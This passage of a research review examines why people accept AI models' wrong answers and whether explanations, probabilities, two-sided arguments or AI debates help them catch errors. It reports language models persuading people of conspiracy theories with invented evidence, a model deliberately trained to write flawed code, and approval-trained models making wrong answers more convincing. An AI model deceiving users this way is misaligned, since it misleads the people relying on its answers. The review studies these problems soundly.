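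In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the checkable claims it made for the theories. Its effect on belief when arguing for the theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. Where it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the standard model's. True statements can still mislead if a speaker selects suggestive ones and leaves out the context, so checking each claim would not have protected participants fully. The comparison with the standard model is a little weaker than one within a single experiment because the experiments recruited their participants separately.

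GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21.4% of conversations. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average among the participants it was supposed to persuade. The model had no instruction to be accurate, so developers can build some resistance to such requests into a model.

### From staged errors to ordinary ones

Costello and colleagues let the models invent evidence in most of their experiments, but people don't give a chatbot that permission when they ask whether a claim is true. The way people responded is the result most likely to carry over to ordinary use. The researchers suggest that people respond to statements that look like facts, which they can't check during a conversation. An invented statistic looks the same to a reader whether the model was told to mislead or made a mistake.

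An instruction to be accurate may not work as well in other cases. It worked with GPT-4o because the model could evidently tell many of its false claims from true ones. When a model is wrong because it lacks the right information, the instruction doesn't supply that information. It might help in cases like some of Arcuschin's, where a model gave a film's correct release date in answer to one question but a wrong date when the question was reversed.

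A detection method that works on one model can also fail on another. Wen and colleagues tested a technique based on a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, which had not been intentionally trained to deceive.

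Staged errors can also be easier to spot than ordinary ones, because researchers can request a defence of any wrong answer, including one that most readers would reject on sight. Ordinary errors fall more often on hard questions, as they did in Si's experiment, so staged experiments could underestimate how often people accept a model's own mistakes. They could also overestimate it, because a model instructed to persuade argues only one side, while a mistaken one may hedge or contradict itself, as GPT-3.5 did about the burial of Charles Evans Hughes. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to collect a model's own errors, request defences of wrong answers to equally hard questions, and compare how often people accept each.

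## When explanations help people catch errors

In most of the experiments described so far, explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Some researchers attribute this to explanations being hard to check, and argue that explanations that make checking easy would help people reject wrong answers.

### Mazes and the effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues treat overreliance as the result of a choice. People can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or spend more effort checking it or solving the problem themselves. They weigh that effort, often without noticing, against what they would gain by being right. If checking an explanation is as much work as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. For example, an AI might justify its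 estimate of the calories in a meal by estimating the calories in each ingredient, but judging those estimates is about as hard as judging the estimate for the whole meal.

They tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. Participants did practice mazes first and learned after each one whether their answer was correct, so they knew that the AI sometimes erred.

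The first experiment compared small, medium and large mazes. Highlighted paths had no detectable effect on overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but in the large ones, which were the hardest to solve alone, they reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. The AI was right four times in five, so people who had only become more suspicious would have rejected many right answers. The rise in accuracy therefore suggests that the highlighted paths helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

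Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes but found none, and they suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be so, but they don't specify in advance how hard a task must be for explanations to help, which makes it easy to fit their account to a null result afterwards. Their interpretation of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues has the same problem. They propose that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to help, and that the explanations for the law-school questions were too complicated.

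The experiments that changed the effort or the reward directly are more convincing. When the AI's path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze, people accepted as many wrong answers as with no explanation. When the part of the path beyond the wall appeared in a different colour, they accepted none, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned 1 cent.

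In the last experiment, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until participants were about equally willing to choose either option. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They evidently valued explanations that saved effort, but these results don't show whether they wanted to check the AI's answer or just finish faster.

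### A rule for when to check

The cost-benefit account can be reduced to a simple rule, which is not a formula from the maze study. Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI's answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and k the cost of checking. Checking then saves p·d·L on average, so it is worthwhile when

p·d·L > k

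The table works this out with invented numbers for a wrong answer that would cost the reader a dollar.

| Situation | p | d | k | p·d·L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without an explanation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 cents | 16 cents | Check |
| Fluent explanation that is no easier to check | 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 cents | 8 cents | Accept |
| Fluent explanation that is easy to check | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 cents | 8 cents | Check |
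| Explanation whose errors are hard to find | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10 cents | 8 cents | Accept |

The fluent explanation in the second row leads the reader to stop checking by making an error seem less likely. This is the right decision if the AI's answers with fluent explanations really are wrong less often. If the AI is still wrong 20% of the time, though, the reader loses money, because accepting every answer costs 20 cents on average, while checking costs 14 cents (10 for the check, plus 4 for the errors it misses). When an explanation halves the cost of the check itself, as in the third row, the average total falls to 9 cents.

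The last row covers explanations that make errors harder to find. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, training on human approval made a model's defences of wrong answers more consistent. Readers who correctly believe that errors are common may still have little reason to look for them in such explanations.

In the maze experiments, the highlighted path made checking easier (lower k), the change of colour also made a check more likely to reveal an error (higher d), and the bonus raised the loss from accepting a wrong answer (higher L). If one answer in five is wrong and a check always reveals it, checking is worth 10 cents at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower. The rule may also explain why payment and feedback together helped the puzzle-solvers Shaw and Nave studied, since payment raises L and feedback shows people how often the AI is wrong.

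The rule assumes that a person who finds an error avoids the whole loss, which is true only if they can then find the right answer or safely decline to give one. It also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer, but Si's fact-checkers sometimes did that when they misread the evidence.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation made verification possible, and looked for complementary performance, which means that a person working with the AI does better than either does alone. All five comparisons where verification was possible showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people also achieved it when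 they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The match is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies' results were public. In two of the five favourable cases, people could question an assistant, which is a different kind of help from a fixed explanation.

Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let readers verify the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, that sentence is enough to verify the answer. If an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still can't tell whether the answer is right, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. This example comes from Fok and Weld, who describe such explanations as plausible but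 wrong. An AI can also give a faulty explanation for a correct answer, and a reader who judges by the explanation then rejects the answer.

A maze is an unusually favourable task because finding a path takes a long search but checking one takes a glance. Fok and Weld compare it to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to confirm. Checking a valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but seeing that a path crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists, so a person who catches the error still has to solve the maze.

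Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. With its help, someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. Both gain little because the AI is usually wrong, and they then have to find the answer themselves.

Some answers can't be checked when the decision is made, whatever the explanation. For example, nobody can confirm today whether a defendant will commit another crime. When an answer can be checked, Fok and Weld think it matters little whether the explanation describes how the AI reached it, as long as the reader can use the explanation to check it. This fits the aim of Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a model to write solutions that were easy to judge.

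The Einstein example depends on a genuine quotation and a reliable source. A chatbot can misquote a source or invent one, so readers have to open the source to check, and most participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* never opened any. A link makes checking easier only for people who are already inclined to check.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

The mazes used a simulated AI and paths drawn by a program, while *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by language models. Two of its three experiments used visual puzzles, in which a grid of nine figures follows a pattern and one figure is missing. The third used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. All three paid participants for correct answers.

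In the first experiment, 27 people chose an answer, then could revise it after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. For half of the session the explanation was a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for the other half it was a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most affected a different model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation, so the explanation made people more confident but not more accurate.

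In the other two experiments, each group had 20 people. Each person answered ten questions, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. The table shows the most relevant groups.

| Task and what participants saw | Right answers accepted | Error recovery (wrong answers corrected) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
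| Logic questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions: answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw the model's probability for each option recovered from more than twice as many errors as those who read an explanation. The abstract calls this difference significant, but the only test of recovery reported in the paper compares all the conditions at once, so it doesn't show that these two groups differ. The explanations also came with Claude's answers, while the probabilities came with answers from DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this type. Cohen and colleagues chose the ten puzzles separately for each condition so that each model got six right and four wrong. Some of the gap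 could therefore come from differences between Claude's four errors and DCNet's.

The statistics also need some caution because, for each task, the paper reports the same test result for the overall differences in recovery as for the differences in accuracy. Two separate measures are unlikely to produce identical results twice, so one set of results is probably a copying mistake.

The result for logic questions is the best evidence so far that AI-written explanations can help people catch errors. All groups judged the same answers from ChatGPT-5, which also supplied the explanations and probabilities. With explanations, people accepted more of the right answers and corrected more of the wrong ones. If explanations had only made people more willing to agree with the AI, they would have corrected fewer wrong answers. Their accuracy was 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. But the correction rate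 is based on four wrong answers from one model, and people still failed to correct the AI in more than half of the cases where it was wrong. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it's unclear how many questions people would have solved alone.

Cohen and colleagues think the results differ because readers have to turn a written description of a visual pattern back into shapes, which burdens working memory, whereas logic questions are already in words. That would also explain why written directions failed in the mazes. But the researchers also asked Claude only to justify the best choice in the puzzles, while they asked ChatGPT-5 to explain how each of the four options in the logic questions related to the argument. Readers could compare those comments, and might have found the case for the right answer even when the AI chose another. Fok and Weld had predicted something similar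 for a maze with three exits, where one path can't show which exit is nearest but three paths can. It's unclear from the experiment whether it mattered more that the logic questions were in words or that their explanations covered every option.

The abstract also describes ratings such as trust and clarity as poor predictors of performance. Confidence diverged from accuracy in the first experiment, but in the other two, people recovered best with the display they rated highest for trust, which was probabilities for the puzzles and explanations for the logic questions.

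### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who has already worked out an answer has done most of the work of checking before they see the AI's answer. If the two answers differ, that suggests one is wrong, which gives the person a reason to reconsider how likely the AI is to be right. Many researchers therefore recommend that people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested some of these, including a delay before the explanation appears. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the features reduced reliance on wrong answers but also on right ones, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Greater reluctance to accept any answer would also reduce reliance on both, so these results are weak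 evidence that the features help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the features as adding effort to simply accepting an answer, which fits the drop in reliance on both right and wrong answers.

In the first experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the two disagreed in 206 cases. The less sure participants had been, the more often they switched to the AI's answer, from 35.9% of the time at the highest level of confidence to 81.8% at the lowest. That is sensible if confidence tracks knowledge. After seeing the AI's answer, they were correct in 64.8% of the cases where the AI was right and 33.7% of those where it was wrong. After they also saw its explanation, the figures were 62.0% and 33.7%. The explanation therefore didn't help people who had already committed to an answer, though with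 27 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Jones and colleagues also had people answer first, and most still switched when GPT-4.5 argued against their answer, whether or not GPT-4.5 was right. A first answer gives people something to compare with the AI's, but it helps only if they have a reason to prefer their own, so it is of little use when they were guessing.

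### Who chooses to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that many people do not decide afresh for each answer, although the rule assumes they do. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primates first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three of which were right. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

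People's existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, were better predictors of whether they checked an answer than anything about the answer itself. Some participants always checked, in some cases because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never saw any need to. For many people, the p in the rule seems to be a fixed opinion about chatbots, and a reader with a fixed p will check too much when the chatbot is reliable and too little when it isn't. This weakens the cost-benefit account as a description of single decisions, though not necessarily of the habits people form over time. The participants also had little to gain by checking, since they earned 10 pence for each question they answered, right or wrong.

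Participants who checked answers with a second AI were more accurate, but those who checked with ordinary web search were not. These are correlations, so people who think of asking a second AI may simply be more skilled. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They also found that people agreed with wrong answers more when they came from a warm, friendly chatbot than from a neutral one. Like fluency, a friendly manner can lower p without making the answer more likely to be right.

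### Whether expertise protects

By the rule, experts should catch more errors than other people, because they know what to look for and can check faster. Evidence from before the current chatbots supports this only in part. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones on these cases, but still got most of them wrong.

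Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a similar pattern from other studies. Junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often than specialists did. People also deferred more when an answer was harder to check, as the cost-benefit account predicts. In one simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI advice.

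Trials with language models have had similar results. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received only correct recommendations, and the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The group given only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group given errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment.

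That gap is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, it scored about 62% on the cases with errors. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the benefit of correct advice. The trial shows that training and a medical degree did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, but it can't show how much worse they did than they would have without AI.

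In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether explanations help experts. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

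Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures give little support for this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step explanations followed it 30.4% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it explained step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis. That difference is one case in 20 and could account for as much as 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage of step-by-step explanations. The advantage was no longer significant on the cases where GPT-4 did equally well or badly in every format, but it remained in a different analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The explanations may therefore have had some benefit beyond the better diagnoses.

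The ranked lists did harm that doesn't show in the averages. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the lists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, two to three times as often as the other groups. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon, and the researchers had expected the format to help. Instead, it may have made it look as if GPT-4 had already compared the alternatives and chosen the top diagnosis.

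Specialists may gain less from AI advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. When the model's answers were biased, the benefit was much smaller, and asking the model for further reasoning did not restore it.

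The most encouraging results involve errors that AI systems made on their own. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists working with AMIE, a medical language model, reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the system usually spotted these, and doctors and AMIE together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when asked. These errors may be easier to catch than the ones planted in other trials, which researchers designed to be plausible and serious.

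Signals about where to look may also help doctors catch errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. In terms of the rule, the traffic light gave doctors a separate estimate of p for each case, with almost no effort on their part. But Qazi and colleagues tested the two signals only together, and the score covers all six cases, so the gain could have come from catching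 more of the errors, trusting the correct recommendations more, or both.

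## Showing the arguments for and against an answer

An ordinary explanation gives a reader one argument and nothing to compare it with. A contrastive explanation shows arguments both for and against an answer, or arguments for two rival answers. Researchers create contrastive explanations by asking a language model to defend each side.

Contrastive explanations could reduce overreliance in two ways. If the model has real facts to cite only for the true side, the false side should look weaker, even to readers who don't know the subject. That would improve their discrimination between right and wrong answers. Alternatively, seeing a counterargument may simply make readers warier of every answer, which would change only their criterion for accepting one.

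### Both sides of a factual claim

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, one group read two short paragraphs by GPT-3.5 about each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. GPT-3.5 wrote both from the same Wikipedia passages it used for its ordinary explanations. This group did not see the verdict GPT-3.5 had given when asked only whether the claim was true.

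When the ordinary explanation was wrong, people who read both sides were correct 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who read the ordinary explanation. When it was right, people who read both sides were correct 73% of the time, compared with 87%. Both differences were significant. GPT-3.5 was right about most of the claims, so the losses outweighed the gains, and overall accuracy works out to about 69%, compared with 74% for ordinary explanations. Reading both sides was not significantly better than reading the passages, whether the ordinary explanation was right or wrong.

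People who read both sides never saw GPT-3.5's verdicts, but their answers matched 73% of its correct verdicts and 44% of its wrong ones. Their ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones (d′) was 0.76, almost the same as the 0.74 for people who read ordinary explanations. They were less inclined to side with GPT-3.5, with a response bias (c) of −0.23 compared with −0.76. The groups were small, so there may be a real difference in d′ that the data don't show.

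The second argument may not have caused all of this change, because readers of ordinary explanations also saw a verdict and readers shown both sides did not. Readers of passages saw no verdict either, and their c was also closer to zero (−0.35). Separating the effect of the second argument from that of the missing verdict would require a group that saw both arguments and the verdict.

At these rates, two-sided explanations lead to more correct decisions than ordinary ones only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. Above that accuracy, they can still be worth showing if accepting a wrong verdict does more harm than rejecting a right one. The harm would have to be about 2.4 times as great for an AI that is right 78% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was, and six times as great for one that is right 90% of the time.

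### How readers chose between the two sides

Participants most often judged by which side seemed stronger (41.8% of their written reasons). One wrote that the supporting argument seemed to be "trying too hard". In another 26.9% of cases, people adopted the answer that both paragraphs pointed to. For example, one false claim referred to the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*. Both paragraphs acknowledged more than one sled, although GPT-3.5 still called the claim true in the supporting one. Sometimes GPT-3.5 did not follow its instructions and called a claim true in the paragraph that should have refuted it, which was a useful clue that it had no good argument against the claim.

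The comparison worked as intended for the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5's refutation was that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had already visited, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. Readers don't need to know any astronomy to see that both arguments fail.

The comparison was much less useful for a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre's 2,326 wins ranked third in major league history. They ranked fifth. GPT-3.5 gave the right rank in the refuting paragraph, but in the supporting one it wrote that he ranked third, which it had made up to fit the claim. Both paragraphs were fluent and cited Wikipedia. Readers could see where the two disagreed but could not tell which was right without knowing baseball or checking the source, and some participants believed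 the wrong one.

Showing both sides therefore seems to help readers catch bad reasoning more than it helps them catch invented facts. The Torre paragraphs might have been much more useful next to the passages, since readers would have known which detail to look up, but no group in the experiment saw the passages and both arguments together. Newer models may also give fewer clues like those that helped with Neptune, because the training on human approval that Wen and colleagues studied could make the false side of a contrastive explanation more convincing.

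### Exam problems with a case against the answer

Palod and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen in every condition of their experiment, which avoids the problem of the missing verdict. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions, to judge answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger collection. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

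One group saw only the answer, another saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of that trace. The remaining groups saw post-hoc explanations that either argued the answer was right (up to 250 words) or gave arguments for and against it (up to 250 words each).

The table uses the rates from the paper's confidence intervals, which differ by about a point from some of its other figures. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

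| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

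Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations were the only kind that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their main comparison doesn't support the word "only". It gives the same accuracy, 60.4%, for two-sided explanations and reasoning traces. It also reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall, which is another name for H. Since half of the answers were right, these two figures determine F:

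F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

For two-sided explanations, H is 0.677 and precision is 0.591, so F is about 0.469. For traces, H is 0.760 and precision is 0.579, so F is about 0.553. These rates again give d′ values of 0.54 and 0.57. The two groups differ mainly in their criterion. Readers of traces accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones, while readers of two-sided explanations were about as ready to accept an answer as people who saw no explanation.

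Readers of two-sided explanations and readers of summaries both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Summary readers accepted 66.0% of the right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw only the answer, and 51.0% of the wrong ones, compared with 54.2%. Two-sided explanations were therefore not the only format that improved both results, although they improved them more.

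### Two readings of the later tests

A regression in the paper's appendix accounts for differences in participants' skill and problem difficulty. It compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For people who saw only the answer, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times those for people who read two-sided explanations (p = 0.032). When the AI was wrong, the odds of accepting its answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017).

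On a favourable reading, two-sided explanations made people more accurate than a bare answer did, and protected them from errors better than one-sided explanations did. But traces must have beaten the bare answer by about the same margin, because accuracy with traces and with two-sided explanations was practically the same in the regression (an odds ratio of 1.01). The appendix has no test of traces against the bare answer, because every other condition is compared with the two-sided one. The result for wrong answers also concerns F alone, so it could reflect a stricter criterion for accepting answers.

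On a more sceptical reading, the experiment was too small to establish any of these differences. In the appendix's direct comparison of rates, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with two-sided explanations than with a bare answer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 17.0. The regression's intervals also look too narrow. Its odds ratio of 0.72 has an interval from 0.53 to 0.97, while the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.74 with a wider interval, from 0.50 to 1.11, which includes 1, meaning no difference. Allowing for differences between people and problems normally widens such an interval. The appendix also contains twelve comparisons of people's judgements, with no reported correction for their number, so one or two low p-values could arise by chance.

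The sceptical reading is more convincing on the statistics. But the results agree with Si's that adding a case against the answer made people less ready to accept it without making them noticeably worse at judging it. From one-sided to two-sided explanations, c moved from −0.42 to −0.19, while d′ rose from 0.44 to 0.54, a difference well within the margin of error. The practical consequence is also similar. At these rates, two-sided explanations lead to more correct decisions than one-sided ones only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time.

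### What the case against contained, and whom it helped

One of the paper's examples suggests why a counterargument might do little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AI correctly answers a question about an integral with four options. The argument for its answer works through the solution. The argument against it lists mistakes somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate result, which would lead to another option. The solution contains none of these mistakes, and a careful reader might notice this and trust the answer more. But a model can list possible mistakes for any calculation, and a reader who can't follow the mathematics may be left with only a general sense of doubt.

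Before each judgement, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Palod and colleagues report that two-sided explanations helped most when people were not confident that they could. Their figures support this for participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time, whose accuracy was 64.0% with two-sided explanations, 61.7% with traces and 47.4% with only the answer. But participants who said they could not solve it at all did slightly better with traces. They were correct 58.9% of the time with traces and 56.7% with two-sided explanations, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted with traces were wrong, against 45.9% with two-sided explanations.

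Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was lowest when they saw two-sided explanations (61.5%) and highest when they saw only the answer (80.0%). Reading an argument against a right answer may have made some of them doubt it. This group was small, however, and the difference could be due to chance.

Two-sided explanations did have one apparent advantage over traces, in that people's impressions of them were a better guide to whether they had judged the answer correctly. When participants said that a two-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they had judged the answer correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 50.9% when they said it had not. With traces the pattern was reversed (55.8% when they said the trace had helped and 66.7% when they said it had not). When participants found a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer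 86.7% of the time, so they may have called traces helpful mainly because they found them convincing. But participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so their decisions may have influenced the ratings as much as the explanations did.

### Explanations that anticipate the reader's answer

The contrastive explanations in these two experiments were the same for every reader, whatever they believed. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to address the mistake a person was likely to make. They start from the idea that someone who asks why the AI chose P usually wants to know why it chose P rather than Q, the answer they expected. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for P, but many of them may apply equally to Q.

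One system for recommending physical exercises uses one model to choose an exercise and a second to predict what an average person would choose. A third component finds how the two choices differ, and a language model turns these differences into an explanation, adding some common knowledge. The explanation leaves out any consideration on which the two choices are equal.

An experiment with 628 people had five groups. One group had no AI, and another saw ordinary explanations of the AI's choice. The other three saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted human choice, a random choice, or the choice the participant had just made. Explanations that used the predicted choice improved people's own skill at the task significantly more than ordinary ones did, and decisions were no less accurate. They also improved skill more than explanations that used a random choice, but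 that difference was only marginally significant. Having people choose first made no significant difference to their learning or accuracy, and it left them feeling less competent and less autonomous.

This outcome is different from catching errors. Better skills should eventually help people notice when an AI is wrong, but the experiment covered only short-term learning. These explanations are also contrastive in a narrower sense than Si's, because they always argue for the AI's choice. If the AI is wrong and the reader's likely choice is right, the system will explain why the right choice is inferior. In that case, an explanation aimed at what the reader already thinks could do more harm than a general one, but testing this would require an experiment that separates right recommendations from wrong ones.

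*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes adding a second explanation that argues against the AI's prediction. Its main hypothesis is that showing both explanations will reduce overreliance without significantly reducing accuracy. Si's experiment suggests that preserving accuracy is the harder part, since overall accuracy was about 5 points lower when people saw both sides than when they saw an ordinary explanation. Finding no significant drop would also be weak evidence that accuracy was preserved, because even a substantial loss may not be statistically significant in a small experiment.

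Miller's 2023 proposal, evaluative AI, goes further by dropping the recommendation. The person forms a hypothesis, and the system gives evidence for and against it and any others the person wants to consider. Buçinca and colleagues describe a later study that turned the idea into an interactive tool, where people could revise their hypotheses and see how the evidence bore on each. People seemed to prefer this to receiving a fixed critique after deciding. That preference matters for whether they would use such a tool, but it doesn't show that they judge better with it.

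### Debates between AI systems

If the two paragraphs are written separately, neither can include a rebuttal of the other. In the Torre example, nobody challenged the made-up rank. As a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check themselves, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate, each defending a different answer, while a person judges. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, which would give the honest side an advantage.

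Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, wrong about half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy is an interactive form of one-sided explanation, much like the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied.

In early experiments, the benefit of debate seems to have depended on what the debaters could see. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates without full access to the relevant information did not make judges more accurate on questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave debaters a source text that the judge could not see, and debate then worked better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement in 2024, where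 human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, and found that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Access to the text plausibly helps because debaters can point out what an opponent has omitted or misquoted, rather than giving the judge only competing assertions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on subjects where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which judges could ask questions.

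Carro and colleagues used claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each, without access to any special source. Each judge saw one session. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The table gives judges' accuracy before and after a session.

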